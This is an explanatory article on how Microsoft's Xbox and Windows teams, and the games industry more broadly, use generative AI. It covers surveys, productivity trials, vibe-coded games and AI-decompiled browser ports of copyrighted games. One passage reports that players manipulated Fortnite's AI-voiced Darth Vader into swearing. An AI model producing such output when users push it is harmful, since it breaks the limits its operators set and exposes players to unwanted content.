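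The main practical worry is that AI-written code makes Windows less reliable. In late 2025, OSnews described four months of strange Windows faults and suspected AI, citing a figure of 30% for the share of Microsoft's new code that AI writes. It also conceded that nobody could reliably say AI was the cause. Windows had plenty of bugs before AI wrote any of it, so tracing particular faults to AI-written code would be better evidence than a rise in faults alone.

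Some people object to AI for other reasons, such as its effect on jobs, and better code would not satisfy them. Others may dislike Copilot but not object to an agent moving a search box by four pixels. Someone who uses the word "Microslop" could belong to either group.

### The internet speed test

Two weeks later, Microsoft gave a clearer example of using AI to make Windows. Windows 11 already had a button for testing internet speed, but it opened a test on Bing in a web browser. The new version runs the test within Windows. Microsoft released it first to Windows Insiders, volunteers who try unfinished versions of Windows.

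Users had asked for a better speed test, and "within a day, Diego [Baca] had a working prototype", Ash wrote on X, according to TechRadar's *Windows 11's new internet speed test was built in a flash*. Microsoft's connectivity team then worked with partners to bring the feature into Windows.

The one-day figure covers only the prototype. A prototype has to work well enough for people to judge the idea, but a finished Windows feature also has to cope with unusual networks, work with screen readers and appear in dozens of languages. That work can take much longer, and AI may speed it up less.

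A speed test is also an easy case for AI. It measures how long data takes to arrive and leave, and anyone can check the result against an existing speed test. Replacing an old dialog that unknown business software relies on would be a harder test of Baca's methods.

Ash said the project showed how AI could turn an idea into something useful faster, "Without AI slop", as quoted in Windows Central. *Windows 11's new speed test feature wasn't vibe coded* contrasts vibe coding with the approach Ash described, in which a person guided the agents. Under the usual definition of vibe coding, the difference depends on whether somebody read the code. The connectivity team had an opportunity to read it, but guiding the agents did not necessarily mean reading everything they wrote.

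Windows Central reported that early online discussion was positive, and one of its writers wanted more features like this one. TechRadar reported that other users feared Microsoft was using AI with "woefully insufficient human oversight", and in its headline described the speed of the work as both impressive and worrying.

The feature offers users no AI functions and replaces something people disliked, so nobody could fairly call it an unwanted AI feature. The remaining objections were to how Microsoft made it.

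### Baca and Stirrup

Baca was speaking about his own team, and it was his job to know how its members worked. Stirrup, a strategist, was speaking about hundreds of colleagues and then about every other company. Baca also gave a specific use, designers fixing code, while Stirrup had said only "We're using AI".

Baca's tone was very different from Stirrup's. He was answering a complaint, and he agreed with it before presenting AI as a way to give users something they had wanted for years. Stirrup treated customers' dislike of AI as an obstacle and told developers who reject the technology that they should not be in business. Baca still drew insults, so being polite and giving a specific example did not prevent a backlash.

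Windows and games also differ as products. Most people use Windows to get to something else, and few would care who drew a dialog if it was clear and worked. Players may value a game partly because particular people wrote and drew it. But players who dislike how a studio works can skip its next game, while office workers usually have to use whatever system their employer installed.

Stirrup left X, and his position at Xbox remained unclear, but Baca does not seem to have suffered professionally. About two weeks after Baca's reply, Ash publicly praised him for building a prototype with AI.

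## What Xbox and other studios use AI for

In one of his Sunday posts, which Grayson reproduces, Stirrup wrote "we use AI, just as all companies do in 2026". Whether that is true, of Xbox or of other companies, depends on what counts as using AI. For decades, game programmers have used the word for the rules that control characters, such as the ghosts that chase Pac-Man. Nearly every studio uses AI in that sense, and nobody minds. Stirrup evidently meant generative AI and coding agents, but people in the games industry use even those for very different kinds of work.

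### Five kinds of use

The most ordinary use is office work, such as drafting emails, summarising reports and researching competitors. Judging by his LinkedIn page, Stirrup uses AI this way in his job. Players never see this work, and banks and insurers use AI in much the same way.

Studios also use AI to help with programming. In 2018 the French publisher Ubisoft presented Commit Assistant, a tool that compared a programmer's new code with about ten years of the company's old code and warned of likely bugs. Coding agents, such as the one Stirrup used at home, can fix the bugs as well.

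AI also helps studios test games and moderate players. King has trained bots to play new *Candy Crush* levels roughly as people do, so that designers can tell how hard a level is before releasing it. *Call of Duty* uses ToxMod, which monitors voice chat and flags abuse that Activision's staff can act on. Neither job requires generative AI, but Square Enix, the Japanese publisher of *Final Fantasy*, wants to use it for testing. The company announced in 2025 that it hoped to automate 70% of its testing and debugging by the end of 2027.

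Artists may use AI for early sketches and placeholders, which are temporary images used until the final art is ready. Sandfall Interactive used some AI-generated textures as placeholders in the 2025 role-playing game *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*. It accidentally left a few in the game at release and replaced them within days.

The last use is in the finished game. For the shooting game *Arc Raiders*, Embark Studios generated some of the characters' speech before release, using software trained on the voices of actors it had hired. In May 2025 Epic Games put a talking Darth Vader in *Fortnite*. AI generated his replies during play, in an imitation of the late James Earl Jones's voice. Players soon got him to swear, and Epic had to fix the problem. A studio can check lines made in advance, but it can only set limits on what a character like this says, and those limits may fail.

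Stirrup's words are good evidence that Xbox uses AI for office work, because that was his job. They also make it likely that Xbox uses AI to help with programming, since "hundreds" of people at Xbox presumably include some programmers. They provide almost no evidence about whether Xbox uses AI for testing, sketches or shipped assets.

### Whether Xbox employees have to use AI

Microsoft has repeatedly said that its game studios can make their own choices about generative AI. In February 2025 Fatima Kardar, who led its work on AI for games, wrote that Xbox's creative leaders would decide how to use the technology and that no single approach would suit every game. Later that year Microsoft told Rolling Stone that it had no mandate to use generative AI in game development, including on a remake of the first *Halo*. When Matt Booty said in February 2026 that Microsoft had issued no directive,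 he was therefore restating an existing policy under a new chief executive.

Sharma's own public remarks have mostly been about what reaches players. In her October memo announcing Xbox Labs, she encouraged developers rather than ordering them, writing that she wanted "our game makers to help shape what these new technologies make possible".

Todd Howard, who runs Bethesda's main studio, told Eurogamer in a 2025 interview that AI was a tool that might help his team revise its work faster. He said that creative intention had to come from human artists, and he ruled out using AI to generate things for the games.

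Some employees have described less choice. Wired reported in 2024 that Activision had approved image generators in 2023 for concept art, the drawings that guide a game's look. An artist there told the magazine that after a round of layoffs, the remaining concept artists were forced to use AI. This is one person's account, and part of it concerns the months before Microsoft bought Activision. Still, a manager several levels down could require employees to use AI even if Microsoft doesn't.

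Whether employees have to use AI may also depend on the job. Microsoft told managers in a 2025 email that using AI was no longer optional, a requirement that is easier to apply to a strategist than to a concept artist. Some Blizzard employees also have a union contract that deals with AI. "Optional" at Xbox probably means that head office lets studios decide, which may not give each employee a choice.

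Other games companies have been more forceful. Parrish links to an October 2026 report whose headline describes Epic forcing "shocked developers" into an "AI-first mode" on a delayed shooter with Marvel and Star Wars characters.

### Call of Duty and Candy Crush

*Call of Duty* is the clearest case of AI-made art in an Xbox-owned game. In December 2024 players noticed that a loading screen in *Black Ops 6* showed a zombie Santa Claus with what looked like six fingers on one hand, a common fault in AI pictures at the time. Two months later a disclosure appeared on the game's Steam page: "Our team uses generative AI tools to help develop some in game assets."

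That sentence confirms that AI was used to make some of the material players see. It doesn't identify the pictures, and "help develop" could mean that an artist painted over a generated image or that the image went into the game nearly unchanged. The Santa may have been AI-made, but Activision did not confirm it.

The next game, *Black Ops 7*, drew the same complaint in November 2025. Players shared calling cards (banners they earn and display beside their names) that seemed to imitate Studio Ghibli's films, a style that had been popular for AI pictures online earlier that year. Activision replied that it used a variety of digital tools, including AI, to support its teams, and that people in its studios still led the creative work. It again did not identify any specific pictures.

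According to Wired's 2024 report, Activision had already sold an AI-generated cosmetic item in *Modern Warfare 3* in late 2023. This was soon after Microsoft completed its purchase of the company and almost three years before Stirrup's posts.

King uses AI in a less visible way. Todd Green, who manages the *Candy Crush* games, told the Associated Press in 2025 that AI helps his designers make new levels and rework old ones. The main game then had more than 18,000 levels, and revising a thousand of them by hand would take a very long time. A *Candy Crush* level is mostly an arrangement of sweets and obstacles, so software can propose one and bots can play it thousands of times. Few players would notice that AI had helped make a level, though they might notice a sixth finger in an AI-generated image.

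During the layoffs of July 2025, unnamed King employees told the trade site MobileGamer.biz that AI tools were replacing level designers, writers and other staff who had spent months building those tools. If that is right, the King layoffs are stronger evidence that AI is taking over games jobs than the general link between Microsoft's data-centre spending and its layoffs.

### Microsoft's game-generating models

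Microsoft has also built AI models that generate a game's images as someone plays. It announced the first, Muse, in February 2025, with a paper in *Nature*. Researchers trained it on about seven years of continuous play from *Bleeding Edge*, a fighting game by Ninja Theory. The data consisted of over a billion images and the buttons players were pressing at the time.

Muse works a little like a chatbot, which predicts the next piece of a text. It converts each image and controller movement into a series of numbers, then predicts what comes next. It can continue a scene from about a second of play, and it can show what a player's button presses would lead to. A designer can also paste a new character into one image and see how the character might behave in the following ones. The images were only 300 by 180 pixels.

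Dom Matthews, the head of Ninja Theory, described Muse as a way for his team to try ideas more quickly and said its purpose was not to generate content. That use would be closer to making early sketches than to making shipped assets.

In April 2025 Microsoft let the public try a later version, which imitated one level of the 1997 shooting game *Quake II* in a web browser. The researchers needed only about a week of recorded play this time, and the model produced a little over ten images a second. It could use only the last 0.9 seconds of play. If a player looked at the floor for a moment and then up again, an enemy might have vanished because the model, unlike an ordinary game, didn't store enemies' positions separately from the images.

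These were research demonstrations, so they are weak evidence of how Xbox makes games. They also use AI differently from a coding agent. An agent writes a program that then runs by itself and does the same thing each time, while a model like Muse generates each image anew. Microsoft's newest project for experimental games is much closer to the agent's approach.

### Xbox Labs

Sharma announced Xbox Labs on 13 October 2026, five days before Stirrup's best-known posts. Gematsu's *Xbox announces Xbox Labs to explore ’emerging technologies’* (2026) reproduces her full memo, which describes a small group of game makers, engineers and scientists under Scott Van Vliet, Xbox's chief technology officer. The group will turn new ideas into things that players and developers can try. It will work in public, share its tools with other developers, and judge itself by whether more people play and create.

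The memo was a response to a craze that had begun only weeks earlier. People were decompiling games, which means working back from the finished program to code a programmer can read and change, and rebuilding them for other machines. Some made ports that run in a browser, with the help of two fairly new web technologies. WebAssembly lets a browser run demanding programs at close to normal speed, and WebGPU lets it make proper use of the computer's graphics chip. Other people put one famous game inside the code of another. *Xbox leans into AI with Xbox Labs* (Albergotti, 2026) calls these combinations mashups and credits AI with altering the industry "in the span of weeks".

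Sharma wrote that such experiments could make great games easier to reach, revive old ones, and let more players become "creators and co-creators". She called these good outcomes even where they challenge Xbox's existing business models. This is surprising from the head of a games publisher, since people had been making many of these projects from games they did not own. Parreno (2026), in *XBOX CEO Asha Sharma Announces XBOX LABS*, notes that other companies would have threatened to sue.

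The memo invites players in general terms to create, but it offers no tool for doing so and doesn't list the games they may alter. It also promises that Xbox will be a responsible steward of its intellectual property. It doesn't say whether Xbox would approve of, for example, a player putting *Halo*'s hero into *Minecraft*.

Sharma justifies getting involved partly by comparing games with programming. Agents became good at coding first, she wrote, because they can write, run and test software, and games share many of those properties. She added that people spend more than 72 billion hours a year playing Xbox games, about five times the estimated time spent writing code worldwide. The first point is a good one for ports, because an agent can compare its version with the original and keep correcting the differences. The second shows only that games have a huge audience, which is no evidence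 that AI can make good games.

The word "AI" does not appear in the memo. Gach (2026), in *Xbox Labs Is A Big Announcement About AI*, made this the main point of his report for Kotaku, a games news site. He noticed that Sharma described games that "have been translated" and "have been remixed" without saying who did this or how, and he added that people were using AI models such as Claude Opus 5.5. Sharma did mention "agents", but did not call them "AI agents".

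Gach suspected that Xbox was worried about accusations of slop. He recalled that Xbox had planned AI-generated gaming tutorials as one of its big features of the year, that the first wave of its AI features had met with scorn, and that Sharma had cancelled the tutorials soon after taking over. Parreno doubts that she was avoiding the word "AI", and the memo does contain enough about agents and code for an informed reader to see what she meant. But Gach's explanation seems more likely, because a casual reader could easily miss the meaning and few Microsoft executives pass up a chance to mention AI.

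If so, the memo supports part of Stirrup's complaint that leaders in gaming are afraid to talk about AI. It gives much weaker support to the idea that Xbox was pretending not to use AI, because almost every news report explained the connection within a day. Corden (2026), in *Microsoft formalizes "Xbox Labs" team, focused on unique tech like backward compatibility*, even put AI experiments in the headline, alongside support for older games and Macs.

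Xbox had been testing its older games in browsers before the announcement, according to Gamereactor's *Browser Gaming Is at the Heart of Xbox Labs' New Push* (2026), so some of the new group's work was already under way. Gamereactor also links the group to Sharma's goal of a billion players a day, far more than consoles alone could reach. It cites a report by IGN's Ryan McCaffrey that Xbox expects the group to release products as well as do research. Xbox did not announce a game, a release date or how it would charge. Fans made the fast browser version of the first *Halo* that McCaffrey mentioned as an example of the browser-gaming craze.

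The first result appeared on 20 October, the day after Stirrup deleted his account. Van Vliet posted a video of the Xbox 360's old menus running in a browser and asked people to name their favourite era. Velasco (2026), in *Xbox Web Browser Demo Teases A Big Return For Classic Xbox 360 Games*, describes someone switching easily between the console's three menu designs. Near the end, the person starts *Halo 3*, but the video stops at the game's opening screen. Sharma shared the video and asked players, "do we like this experiment?"

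Menus are far easier to run than a game, so the video is weak evidence of how well *Halo 3* would play. Van Vliet's post also did not explain what part AI played in making it. By early December, Xbox Labs did not appear to have released anything players could try.

### How many developers use AI

The best-known figures come from the Game Developers Conference (GDC), an annual industry event in San Francisco. In its latest survey, published in January 2026, 36% of respondents used generative AI at work, the same share as a year earlier. The survey covered more than 2,300 people who work in games.

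Among people in publishing, marketing and support jobs, 58% used the tools, compared with 30% of people at game studios. Senior managers used them more than junior staff. This fits Stirrup's experience. A strategist at head office works among the heaviest users and could easily overestimate how common AI is among people who draw or write for a living.

GDC also asked those who used the tools what they used them for. The right-hand column below multiplies the percentage for each answer by 36% to give a rough share of everyone surveyed.

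| Task | Share of AI users | Rough share of all respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Research and brainstorming | 81% | 29% |
| Emails and other daily tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Help with code | 47% | 17% |
| Prototypes | 35% | 13% |
| Testing and debugging | 22% | 8% |
| Generating assets | 19% | 7% |
| Features that players use | 5% | 2% |

Only about one respondent in 14 used AI to generate assets, and some of those assets were probably placeholders. Most of the use was for things that players don't see and few feel strongly about.

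Meanwhile, the share of developers who thought generative AI was bad for the industry had risen from 18% in 2024 to 30% in 2025 and 52% in 2026. In the latest survey, 7% thought it was good. Artists were among the most hostile, with 64% calling it bad, followed closely by designers and writers. Coding is one of the things AI does best, but 59% of programmers also thought it was bad for the industry.

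The GDC survey's respondents were volunteers rather than a random sample, so people with strong opinions may be over-represented. The survey was also at least nine months old when Stirrup posted, and coding agents had improved greatly in that time. The share of AI users in October was probably higher, perhaps much higher among programmers.

Parrish links to a newer report on Steam Next Fest, an event where studios release free demos of upcoming games. According to the report, the share of games there that used AI had risen from one in five to one in three by October 2026. The figure is for games rather than people, and many of the studios at such events are tiny. It also relies on studios disclosing their AI use, so the real share could be larger.

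### Why AI companies report higher figures

By contrast, Google Cloud, which sells AI services to games companies, published a survey in August 2025 in which 87% of developers said they were using AI agents. The polling firm Harris surveyed 615 developers in the United States, South Korea, Norway, Finland and Sweden. Unity, which sells a game engine with AI features, reported in 2024 that 62% of studios used AI.

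The wording of the questions explains some of the gap. GDC asked people about generative AI in their own jobs. A question about AI anywhere in a studio's work also covers bots that test levels, and people asked about "agents" may count anything from a chatbot to a program that runs a whole build overnight.

Surveys also differ in whether they count people or companies. Findings that a third of workers use AI and that most companies do can both be accurate, because a studio counts as a user if just one employee uses it. Suppose each person has a 36% chance of using AI, regardless of what colleagues do. At a studio of five, the chance that nobody uses it is 0.64 to the fifth power, or about 11%, so 89% of such studios would have at least one user. At a studio of ten, the figure would be almost 99%. Real colleagues influence each other, and some studios forbid AI, so the true numbers would be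 lower.

The choice of respondents can also affect the results. A technology company may survey its own customers or people who make decisions about software, and neither group includes many illustrators. The company also chooses which result to put in the headline. Google's figure could still be accurate, and Harris is an established pollster, but Google had an obvious interest in telling studios that their competitors were already using AI.

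### Whether "all companies" holds

Taken literally, Stirrup's claim is wrong. Finji and ConcernedApe, the small companies that Bea named, oppose generative AI, and GDC's 2025 survey found that only about half of developers worked at a company that had adopted it. The claim is even less accurate outside games. In late 2025 the US Census Bureau found that fewer than one in five American businesses used AI. That share has surely risen since, but many businesses, such as restaurants, hairdressers and plumbers, probably still don't use it.

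He may have meant only large companies. That claim is much more plausible, and almost certainly true of Xbox, because among thousands of office workers somebody will be using a chatbot, with or without permission. Nexon's chief executive, Junghun Lee, made a similar claim in November 2025, saying it was best to assume that every game company was using AI. Several small studios replied publicly that they were not.

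## Whether a prompt can make a game, and whether studios can refuse AI

In a post that Grayson reproduces, Stirrup also said of AI, "You can make a game with a simple prompt," and promised "custom, tailored games" with everything a player wants in them. By October 2026 this was true of small games, but much less true of the large games that a company like Xbox sells and depends on.

### Stirrup's own game

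Stirrup spent three hours on his own game, so it is weak evidence that a "simple prompt" can make one. He called it "my little bad game", according to GamesRadar+. Press reports don't explain what the player does in it, and he does not seem to have released it, so his is the only assessment available. People are usually proud of a first attempt, so "bad" is probably accurate. When he called it "improvable", he was guessing what more prompting would do.

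He may have made the job harder by choosing Unreal. Hugging Face's *VibeGame* describes attempts to build a simple grass-cutting game with a coding agent in Roblox, in Unity and on a web page. It recommends a platform that handles much of the detail and that AI models understand well. A web game is mostly text, and models are trained on huge numbers of web pages. Unreal keeps much of a game in files that an agent can't read as text, so it has to work through the engine's editor.

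### How an agent builds a small game

If someone asks for a game in which a frog crosses a busy road, the agent first decides the details the request left out, such as whether players see the road from above and what happens when a car hits the frog. It then writes a program built around a loop. About 60 times a second, the loop checks which keys the player is pressing, moves the frog and the cars, works out whether any of them overlap, and redraws the screen.

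Next, the agent runs the program. The first attempt may stop with an error message identifying the faulty line, which the agent corrects. The second may run but show an empty road because the frog is drawn underneath it. This produces no error message, so the agent takes a screenshot, sees that the frog is missing and moves it on top of the road. The agent can also write another program that presses the keys and checks whether the frog can reach the other side.

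The person then plays the game and asks for changes, such as slower cars or a better splash. The agent edits the code and runs its tests again, but it still relies on the person to judge whether crossing the road is boring.

### Small games made from prompts

AI models got noticeably better at making games from prompts during 2026. In July, Sweigart asked Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.8 for a batch of generic games (*Vibe Coded Games Experiments*, 2026). It produced working versions of *Tetris*, *Snake* and *Space Invaders*, among others, but some of the games were rough, some failed altogether, and Sweigart would not have paid 99 cents for any of them.

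Sweigart drew a comparison with "Juice It or Lose It", a well-known talk in which two developers add bounces, sounds and flying fragments to a plain brick-breaking game. The rules stay the same, but the game becomes far more enjoyable. The AI-made games had the rules but lacked most such effects.

Three months later the results were better. In *The October inflection point for vibe game development* (2026), Simon Willison, an experienced programmer, describes four browser games that he made without looking at the code and enjoyed playing. One of them, *Tree Appreciator*, came from a single request to Claude Opus 5.5. It shows two computer-drawn trees and asks the player to find three differences between them. The model also made another game, *Battle Drones*, much more fun when Willison told it to "Make it a LOT more fun".

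This surprised Willison. Earlier models could make something that looked like a game, but he had doubted that they could design a fun one. He still found OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra slightly behind at this. His enjoyment of his own games doesn't show that other people would buy them, but he put them online, so anyone can try them. Publishing also takes little effort. In the set-up Willison describes, each new version of a game appears on the web about 30 seconds after the agent saves it.

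*Emberwick*, a fantasy role-playing game, was a bigger idea and took more than one prompt. Willison first asked for a village with companions, furnished houses and walls that turn transparent when the player goes inside. The agent built it, but Willison decided what was missing. He noticed that the land was completely flat and asked for hills, along with a tunnel between two basements and a cave with a sleeping troll.

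Stirrup was right that a simple prompt can make a game, and probably right that his own could improve. Willison thinks the new difficulty is finding original and delightful ideas.

### What a commercial game still needs

A spot-the-difference game has to amuse someone for ten minutes, but a $70 game has to hold a player's interest for 20 hours or more. Its designers therefore have to decide what players learn, when the game gets harder and why anyone would keep playing. They also have to balance the game, because if one weapon beats all the others, everyone will use it and the work on the others is wasted. Bots can help find such a weapon, just as King's bots help find hard *Candy Crush* levels, but a perfectly balanced game can still be dull.

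Art direction means making thousands of characters, buildings and menus look like they belong in the same world. An AI model can produce each of them quickly, but somebody still has to choose the style and reject whatever doesn't fit, and this takes longer the more the model produces.

Performance and certification suit agents better, because a computer can measure most of the results. Unlike a prototype, a released game has to run smoothly on every machine it supports, including the Xbox Series S, which has much less memory than the more expensive Series X. It also has to pass tests that Microsoft, Sony and Nintendo run before allowing games onto their consoles. They check, for example, that a game handles a controller's battery dying.

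After a game goes on sale, the studio has to fix bugs, run servers, deal with cheats and often add new material for years. Vibe coding makes this work riskier, because an AI agent that fixes one part of the code may break another.

A parent who makes a game for one child needs almost none of this, so Stirrup's claim about "custom, tailored games" is much stronger for personal games than for commercial ones. Personal games may take up some of the time people now spend on games they buy, which would trouble every studio, whether or not it uses AI.

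### Porting in a weekend

When Stirrup claimed that months of porting work now take a weekend, he was probably thinking of the recent craze for browser ports that prompted Xbox Labs.

Most of these ports start with decompilation. A compiler turns a programmer's code into machine instructions and usually discards comments and names such as "player_health", so someone has to work out what each fragment does and write readable code that does the same. In the strictest projects, they compile the new code and compare the result with the original byte by byte, which gives an agent an exact test of its work.

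In *Vibe-Coded Browser Ports Of Games Work Perfectly, Unfortunately*, Parker (2026) attributes the craze for browser ports to Claude Opus 5.5, which is extremely good at decompiling. Hundreds of AI-decompiled projects appeared within a couple of weeks. Once the code is readable, the porter replaces the parts that handle the old console's controller, graphics, sound and network, and compiles the rest to WebAssembly for the browser.

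The first *Halo* seems to fit Stirrup's description best. Mitchell Hynes adapted the original Xbox version and kept its split-screen mode, according to GenerationAmiga's *Free Halo* (2026). But TechSpot's *You can now play the original Halo in your browser* notes that the port appeared days after other people published a decompilation of the game. Hynes worked quickly partly because the hardest step was already done.

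*Grand Theft Auto: Vice City* is a poor example of AI porting. A team called DOS Zone had a browser version by December 2025, Parreno (2025) reported in *Grand Theft Auto*. That was well before the autumn craze. The browser version uses reVC, according to Club386's *You can now play GTA Vice City directly from your browser*. Fans had made reVC years earlier, before coding agents existed, by reconstructing the game's engine. Parker lists *Vice City* among the AI-decompiled ports and may have played a different version, but anyone porting the game could have started from the fans' work.

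*The Simpsons: Hit and Run* had an even easier starting point, because its original source code leaked in 2021. A web graphics programmer used the leak to build a full browser version and found the sound the hardest part. Parker may again have played another version, but an agent that starts from the original source code has much less to do than one that starts from a disc.

Other ports show how much the time can vary. A browser version of *Half-Life 2* took two people three months, according to Tom's Hardware, and some complex animations still failed. TechSpot's *I Vibecoded Morrowind, Duke Nukem, and Serious Sam Onto an iPhone* describes someone who cannot code making three iPhone ports with AI agents. Public code exists for versions of all three games, including an engine for *Morrowind* that volunteers spent many years building, so the agents probably worked from existing code.

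The ports run well. Parker found some of them close to flawless, and *The Simpsons* could target 240 frames per second, far more than the original. Parker also tried four versions of *Halo*, one of which had working online servers with little lag. TechSpot said earlier reports had found Hynes's campaign stable but his 128-player mode less reliable. *Vice City* also ran smoothly, although a Notebookcheck tester could not get a controller to work with it on a desktop computer.

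The games are easier to port because they are old. The PlayStation 3 had about 512 megabytes of memory, and Parker's browser was using about 1,200 while Parker wrote the article. Fitting a new game onto a weaker machine is often the worst part of a commercial port, but these porters were moving old games onto more powerful machines.

Stirrup's timescale of a weekend is therefore believable for getting an old game running on a new machine when readable code exists. Xbox should have the original code for many of its games, so he may have been right about part of what its porting teams do. A port would still need certification, testing on many machines, support and licences. Licences matter for a game like *Vice City*, whose radio stations play dozens of well-known songs.

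### The ports' legal position

Microsoft owns *Halo* and Take-Two owns *Vice City*. The rights to *The Simpsons: Hit and Run* are more complicated, because Disney owns the characters and the game's publisher later became part of Activision. None of these companies appears to have approved the browser versions.

In the United States, putting a copyrighted game online without permission is normally infringement, even if the porter charges nothing. Courts have sometimes allowed people to decompile software for a limited purpose, such as making their own game work on a console, but this does not let them give away the whole game. Some fan projects distribute only their reconstructed code and ask players to supply the art and sound from a copy they own. That reduces the legal risk, but the code may still infringe. Take-Two sued several people behind one such project, reVC, in 2021.

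AI mostly changes how hard the law is to enforce. Parker expects companies to get ports removed and other people to make new ones just as quickly. Parker's article also links to an earlier report of Activision and Bethesda cracking down on AI-made *Modern Warfare 2* and *Fallout* projects. Both companies belong to Xbox. Its chief executive praised this kind of experiment soon afterward, but given the crackdown, people making ports could not safely treat her praise as permission.

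### What "the business of being a business" assumes

Even a perfect weekend port would not prove that a studio needs AI to survive, because that conclusion also depends on Stirrup's unstated premise that AI saves so much time or money that studios without it fail.

Programming is only part of a game's cost. If it accounts for 30%, and AI doubles programmers' speed but changes nothing else, the game costs 15% less. Tripling their speed would save 20%, and even free, instant code would save only 30%. Those savings are useful, but the difference in sales between a hit and a failure is far larger, so a studio might do better to spend the money on a good designer.

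The premise is stronger if AI also speeds up art, testing and writing, or if rivals use the savings to make bigger games. Players might then expect more than a studio without AI can afford to make. This would hurt a large studio that competes on size more than a small one that sells a particular style.

### How much faster AI makes programmers

The best-known trials of AI coding tools have studied programmers in general rather than game programmers. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) summarises the early ones, which tested GitHub Copilot when it mainly suggested the next few lines of code. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) describes a 2025 trial by METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do. METR began a follow-up later in 2025.

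| Period of the tools | Participants | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early Copilot | Programmers writing a small web server | 55.8% faster |
| Early Copilot | 4,867 developers in three field experiments | 26% more tasks completed |
| Early 2025 | 16 experienced developers, 246 tasks on large projects | Tasks took 19% longer |
| Late 2025 | 10 developers from the previous trial | About 18% faster |
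| Late 2025 | 47 new participants | About 4% faster, too small to distinguish from no effect |

The Copilot trials are now dated. One used a small, self-contained task, which suits AI, and the field experiments counted completed tasks without establishing that they were equally valuable. The gains were also uneven. Access to Copilot raised weekly code submissions by 12.9% to 21.8% at Microsoft and by 7.5% to 8.7% at the consulting firm Accenture.

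The 2025 slowdown attracted attention because the developers believed AI had made them 20% faster. The study had only 16 participants, so the result was imprecise, and tasks could plausibly have taken anywhere from 2% to 39% longer with AI (METR, 2026). The participants were also experts, which left less for AI to add, and their tools are now far out of date. The study still shows that people can misjudge how AI affects their speed. Stirrup had never made a game the slow way, so he had nothing to compare his weekend with.

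METR had difficulty running its follow-up trial because many developers would no longer work without AI, which the trial required for some tasks (Bowley, 2026, *METR’s developer productivity research*). If the people who gain most from AI don't take part, the result will understate the gain. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once. It concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much.

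A reanalysis of the same data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), still found only modest effects. It estimates a 6% speedup overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The developer who gained most was about 25% faster with AI.

People report much larger gains when asked. In a survey published in May by METR (2026), the typical respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but put the increase in the value of the work at 1.4 to 2 times. The gap makes sense because people spend some of the time they save on things that were not worth doing before. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the 2025 trial.

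Faster coding can also create a queue of changes waiting for review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) is a study of a company that set a "2x" target for its work with AI. If a studio reviews every change, its senior programmers may spend all day reading code. A studio that skips review gets the full speed but may have problems with the code later, although the study cites an experiment in which AI-assisted code was no harder for later developers to maintain.

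*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026), a November review of this research, found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes, of which a typical study used about five. It concluded that AI coding assistants can support productivity but that no simple conclusion holds everywhere. Agents have improved so much since these trials that the gain in late 2026 is probably larger than any of the 2025 figures. The gain would still have to be enormous, and extend well beyond programming, for Stirrup's premise to hold across the industry.

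### Epic's "AI-first" order

Epic Games, which makes *Fortnite* and the Unreal engine, is trying something close to what Stirrup recommended. On 12 October 2026, Bloomberg reported that Epic had delayed a game with Disney's Marvel and Star Wars characters and was moving its developers to an "AI-first" approach. *Epic Games delays Disney project and pivots to "AI-first" game development* (Raisbeck, 2026) reports that internal memos called for "no more hand-written code" and for art "generated with full AI workflows". Developers would direct tools such as Claude and check the results.

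Epic laid off about 1,000 people in March, then found it had underestimated how many it needed for its Disney game, according to The A.V. Club's *Epic Games tells employees to use AI to get Disney game done*. Employees were reportedly stunned when told to use AI, and many hoped the announcement was a joke. Epic's spokesperson described the approach more gently, as "AI-accelerated development" led by the company's developers.

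Tim Sweeney, Epic's chief executive, wrote that the aim was to let staff "build MORE and BETTER stuff", rather than do the same work with fewer people. He may mean it, but Epic is also adding AI to the next version of Unreal, and a big game made this way would be a good advertisement for it.

The experiment has no result yet. Epic had planned to release the game in March 2027 and has not given a new date, according to Gamereactor's *Disney Shooter Team Reportedly Told to Stop Writing Code by Hand* (2026). Even the eventual outcome may be hard to interpret, because the layoffs could explain a failure and Spider-Man's appeal could partly explain a success.

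### Studios that have refused

Hooded Horse, which publishes the medieval city-building game *Manor Lords*, forbids AI-generated assets in its contracts with developers. Its chief executive, Tim Bender, said in January 2026 that he also advises them against using AI placeholders, because one might end up in the finished game. *Manor Lords* sold two million copies within a month of its release in 2024.

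That success, like the much greater success of *Stardew Valley*, came before coding agents worked well, so neither game shows that a studio will be able to succeed without AI in 2030. *Arc Raiders*, which used AI-generated speech, had sold more than 12 million copies by January 2026, but probably few people bought it for the speech. These cases show that a studio can succeed with or without AI-made assets, but not how much AI helps or hurts, and nobody keeps a good list of the studios that failed either way.

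Refusing all AI is becoming difficult. A developer who hires people for all the art may still use Unreal, search the web or buy sound effects from a shop that sells AI-made ones. Most studios that refuse AI will have to decide which uses to refuse. A studio that rejects AI art but lets agents fix bugs gives up only part of the savings.

### Reasons for refusing

Many developers refuse AI because they think it makes games worse. A model tends to produce the most familiar version of a request, so studios that rely on it may end up with similar characters and jokes. Willison's experience suggests that AI doesn't always make games worse, since he got games he liked with very little guidance. Studios can also discard poor output, but someone has to find it, and some artists would rather paint than check hundreds of generated images.

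Others refuse AI to protect jobs. If AI lets one artist do the work of three, a studio may lay off the other two. Sweeney answers that the studio could make more games instead. Cheaper production has sometimes enlarged an industry, but that would depend on players buying the extra games. Epic said its March layoffs had nothing to do with AI, but employees who have just lost 1,000 colleagues may doubt a promise of more work. A single studio can protect its own staff for a while by refusing AI, but not if rivals' prices fall enough to draw away its customers.

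Lack of consent is a separate objection that would remain even if AI made better games and eliminated no jobs. Companies trained many image models on pictures from the internet without asking the artists, and the models can imitate those artists' styles. AI companies generally reply that American law permits this as fair use. In June 2025 a federal judge in California largely agreed in a case about books, but ruled that Anthropic could not rely on fair use to keep a library of pirated copies. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle.

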